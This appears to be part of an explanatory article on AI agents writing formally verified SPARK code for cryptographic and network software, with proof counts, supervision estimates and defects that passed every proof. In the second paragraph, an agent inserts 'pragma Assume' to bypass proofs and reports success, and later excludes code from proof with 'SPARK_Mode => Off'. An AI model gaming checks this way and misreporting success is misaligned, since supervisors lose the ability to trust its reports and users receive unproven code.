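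When a proof failed, the agent first had to decide whether the cause was a bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver. Under the rules in its instruction file, it had to try simple fixes, such as a tighter type or a better precondition, before giving the solver more time. After each project, the agent added what it had learned to the file.

Early on, an agent couldn't prove some obligations for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and reported success. The supervisor noticed, and Philipp banned this use of the command. The agent later used the setting `SPARK_Mode => Off` to exclude code from proof in many places. Philipp couldn't ban this setting because some code, such as network access, needs it, so people still had to look for misuse.

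#### What the 49,280 obligations cover

GNATprove proved every obligation that it generated for the finished collection, apart from a few that went to the proof assistant Isabelle:

| Part | Lines of code | Obligations | What the proofs establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | 34,820 | Correct results for SHA-2, SHA-3, AES and X25519. For most of the rest, including the post-quantum schemes, no run-time errors |
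| IKEv2, for private networks | 6,700 | 2,039 | No run-time errors |
| TLS 1.3 and a Matrix chat client | 15,000 | 3,496 | No run-time errors |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | 2,696 | Correct parsing. For signatures, no run-time errors |
| SSH transport | 3,800 | 1,190 | No run-time errors |
| Hash map | 1,800 | 5,039 | Correct results |
| Total | 77,700 | 49,280 | |

A proof that code computes correct results compares the code with a simpler model written in ghost code. For X25519, which two parties use to agree on a key, the model is arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The other proofs establish less, so a TLS client with no run-time errors could still accept a forged certificate. None of the network protocols has a security proof, and the SSH, IKEv2 and Matrix programs are prototypes.

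A person wrote the hash map's code and contracts, which makes it an exception in the experiment. It has 2% of the lines but 10% of the obligations, partly because a full contract gives the tool much more to prove. The agents' share is the remaining 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations.

#### The estimate of 20 to 40 times less supervision

Philipp estimates that the agents needed 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM, another post-quantum scheme. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, for a similar implementation with a proof that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agent took about six hours:

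240 / 6 = 40

Including the time for review and for building the instruction file roughly doubles the agent's figure and lowers the ratio to 20.

The comparison covers one scheme and one developer, and an experienced developer might have been faster. It also covers only the absence of run-time errors, so it gives little indication of the effort needed to prove that results are correct. Philipp calls it illustrative. The absolute figures are more informative. ML-KEM, FrodoKEM and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. Even if a skilled person needed only a quarter of the junior developer's time, the agents would still have saved most of the labour.

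#### Two defects that passed every proof

FrodoKEM hides a message in a grid of numbers, with two, three or four message bits in each number, depending on the version of the scheme. The agent's encoder always used two, which is correct only for the smallest version. Every proof still succeeded, because GNATprove was checking only for errors such as overflows and reads outside an array, and the encoder had none. The known-answer tests for the smallest version also passed, and only the tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

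The other defect was in SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides calculate their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order:

- The standard requires HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id).
- The agent wrote HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id).

Here ‖ means joining values end to end, K is the shared secret, H is a hash of the opening exchange, and X is a letter that identifies which key to make. The opening exchange succeeded because it depends on H but not on the keys. The first encrypted packet then failed because OpenSSH had calculated different keys. If the agent had tested its client only against its own server, both would have made the same mistake and the connection would have worked.

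A contract could have ruled out either defect, but an agent that misread the order of the SSH values could easily have put the wrong order in the contract too.

#### Isabelle proofs and timing leaks

The SMT solvers couldn't prove a few true obligations, including one about byte positions in ML-KEM and one about swapping the rows and columns of an 8 × 8 grid of bits in AES. The solvers' output showed only that these obligations were still open, which gave the agent little to work with. Philipp gave the agent a second instruction file, for Isabelle, and it wrote the proofs there with feedback on each step. This illustrates the advantage de Moura claims for proof assistants, although the agent needed it for very few obligations.

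Timing leaks needed a different check, since these contracts don't cover running time. For example, a function might compare a secret code with a guess one byte at a time and stop at the first difference. It always returns the right answer, but it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first three bytes are correct than one whose first byte is wrong, so an attacker can work out the code byte by byte.

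Philipp checked several cryptographic modules for such leaks with two tools. TIMECOP looks for branches and memory accesses that depend on secret data, and dudect measures running times and tests for statistical differences. Both examine actual runs, so they can miss a leak that those runs don't trigger. But they gave the agent a clear pass-or-fail test to work towards.

### The work that remains for people

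At Airbus, people wrote the contracts and the code, and WP automated most of the proving. At secunet, agents also took over writing the contracts and the code, but the supervisor still had to check the contracts against the standards, decide which checks the agents had to pass, and notice when an agent had avoided a check.

AWS and secunet both found wrong specifications by checking their software against independent references. AWS used its old engine, and secunet used published test examples and programs such as OpenSSH. A company building a new kind of product may have no such reference, so it would depend much more on careful reading to find mistakes in its contracts. Tests written by the agent are a poor substitute, because the agent can make the same mistake in the tests and the contracts. Philipp didn't audit the generated tests separately.

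Reviewers can save a lot of work by reading only the contracts, if the contracts are good. In mmapped.blog's *Kirk, Scotty, and Spock*, a programmer describes having Claude write and prove a fast exponentiation function in SPARK, which took about an hour. The interface, including the contract, made up about a quarter of the code, and the programmer would review only that part closely. A later version worked for any suitable data type and any multiplication operation. Its interface included three axioms, such as a × (b × c) = (a × b) × c. These axioms would be false if the operation were subtraction, so a reviewer would also need to check how other code uses the function.

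It is too early to compare maintenance costs. Airbus and AWS both reported that proofs made later changes easier, but secunet's report covers only the initial development. The secunet agents copied the FrodoKEM code for each version of the scheme instead of sharing it, so a future correction may have to be made and proved several times.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications alongside their written standards. With a formal specification for SSH, the agent's code would have failed a proof instead of an interoperability test. Airbus already treats contracts as its official requirements for individual functions. But Moy and Ledinot note that the requirements for the software as a whole were in ordinary language, so Airbus continued to test whether the proved functions worked together.
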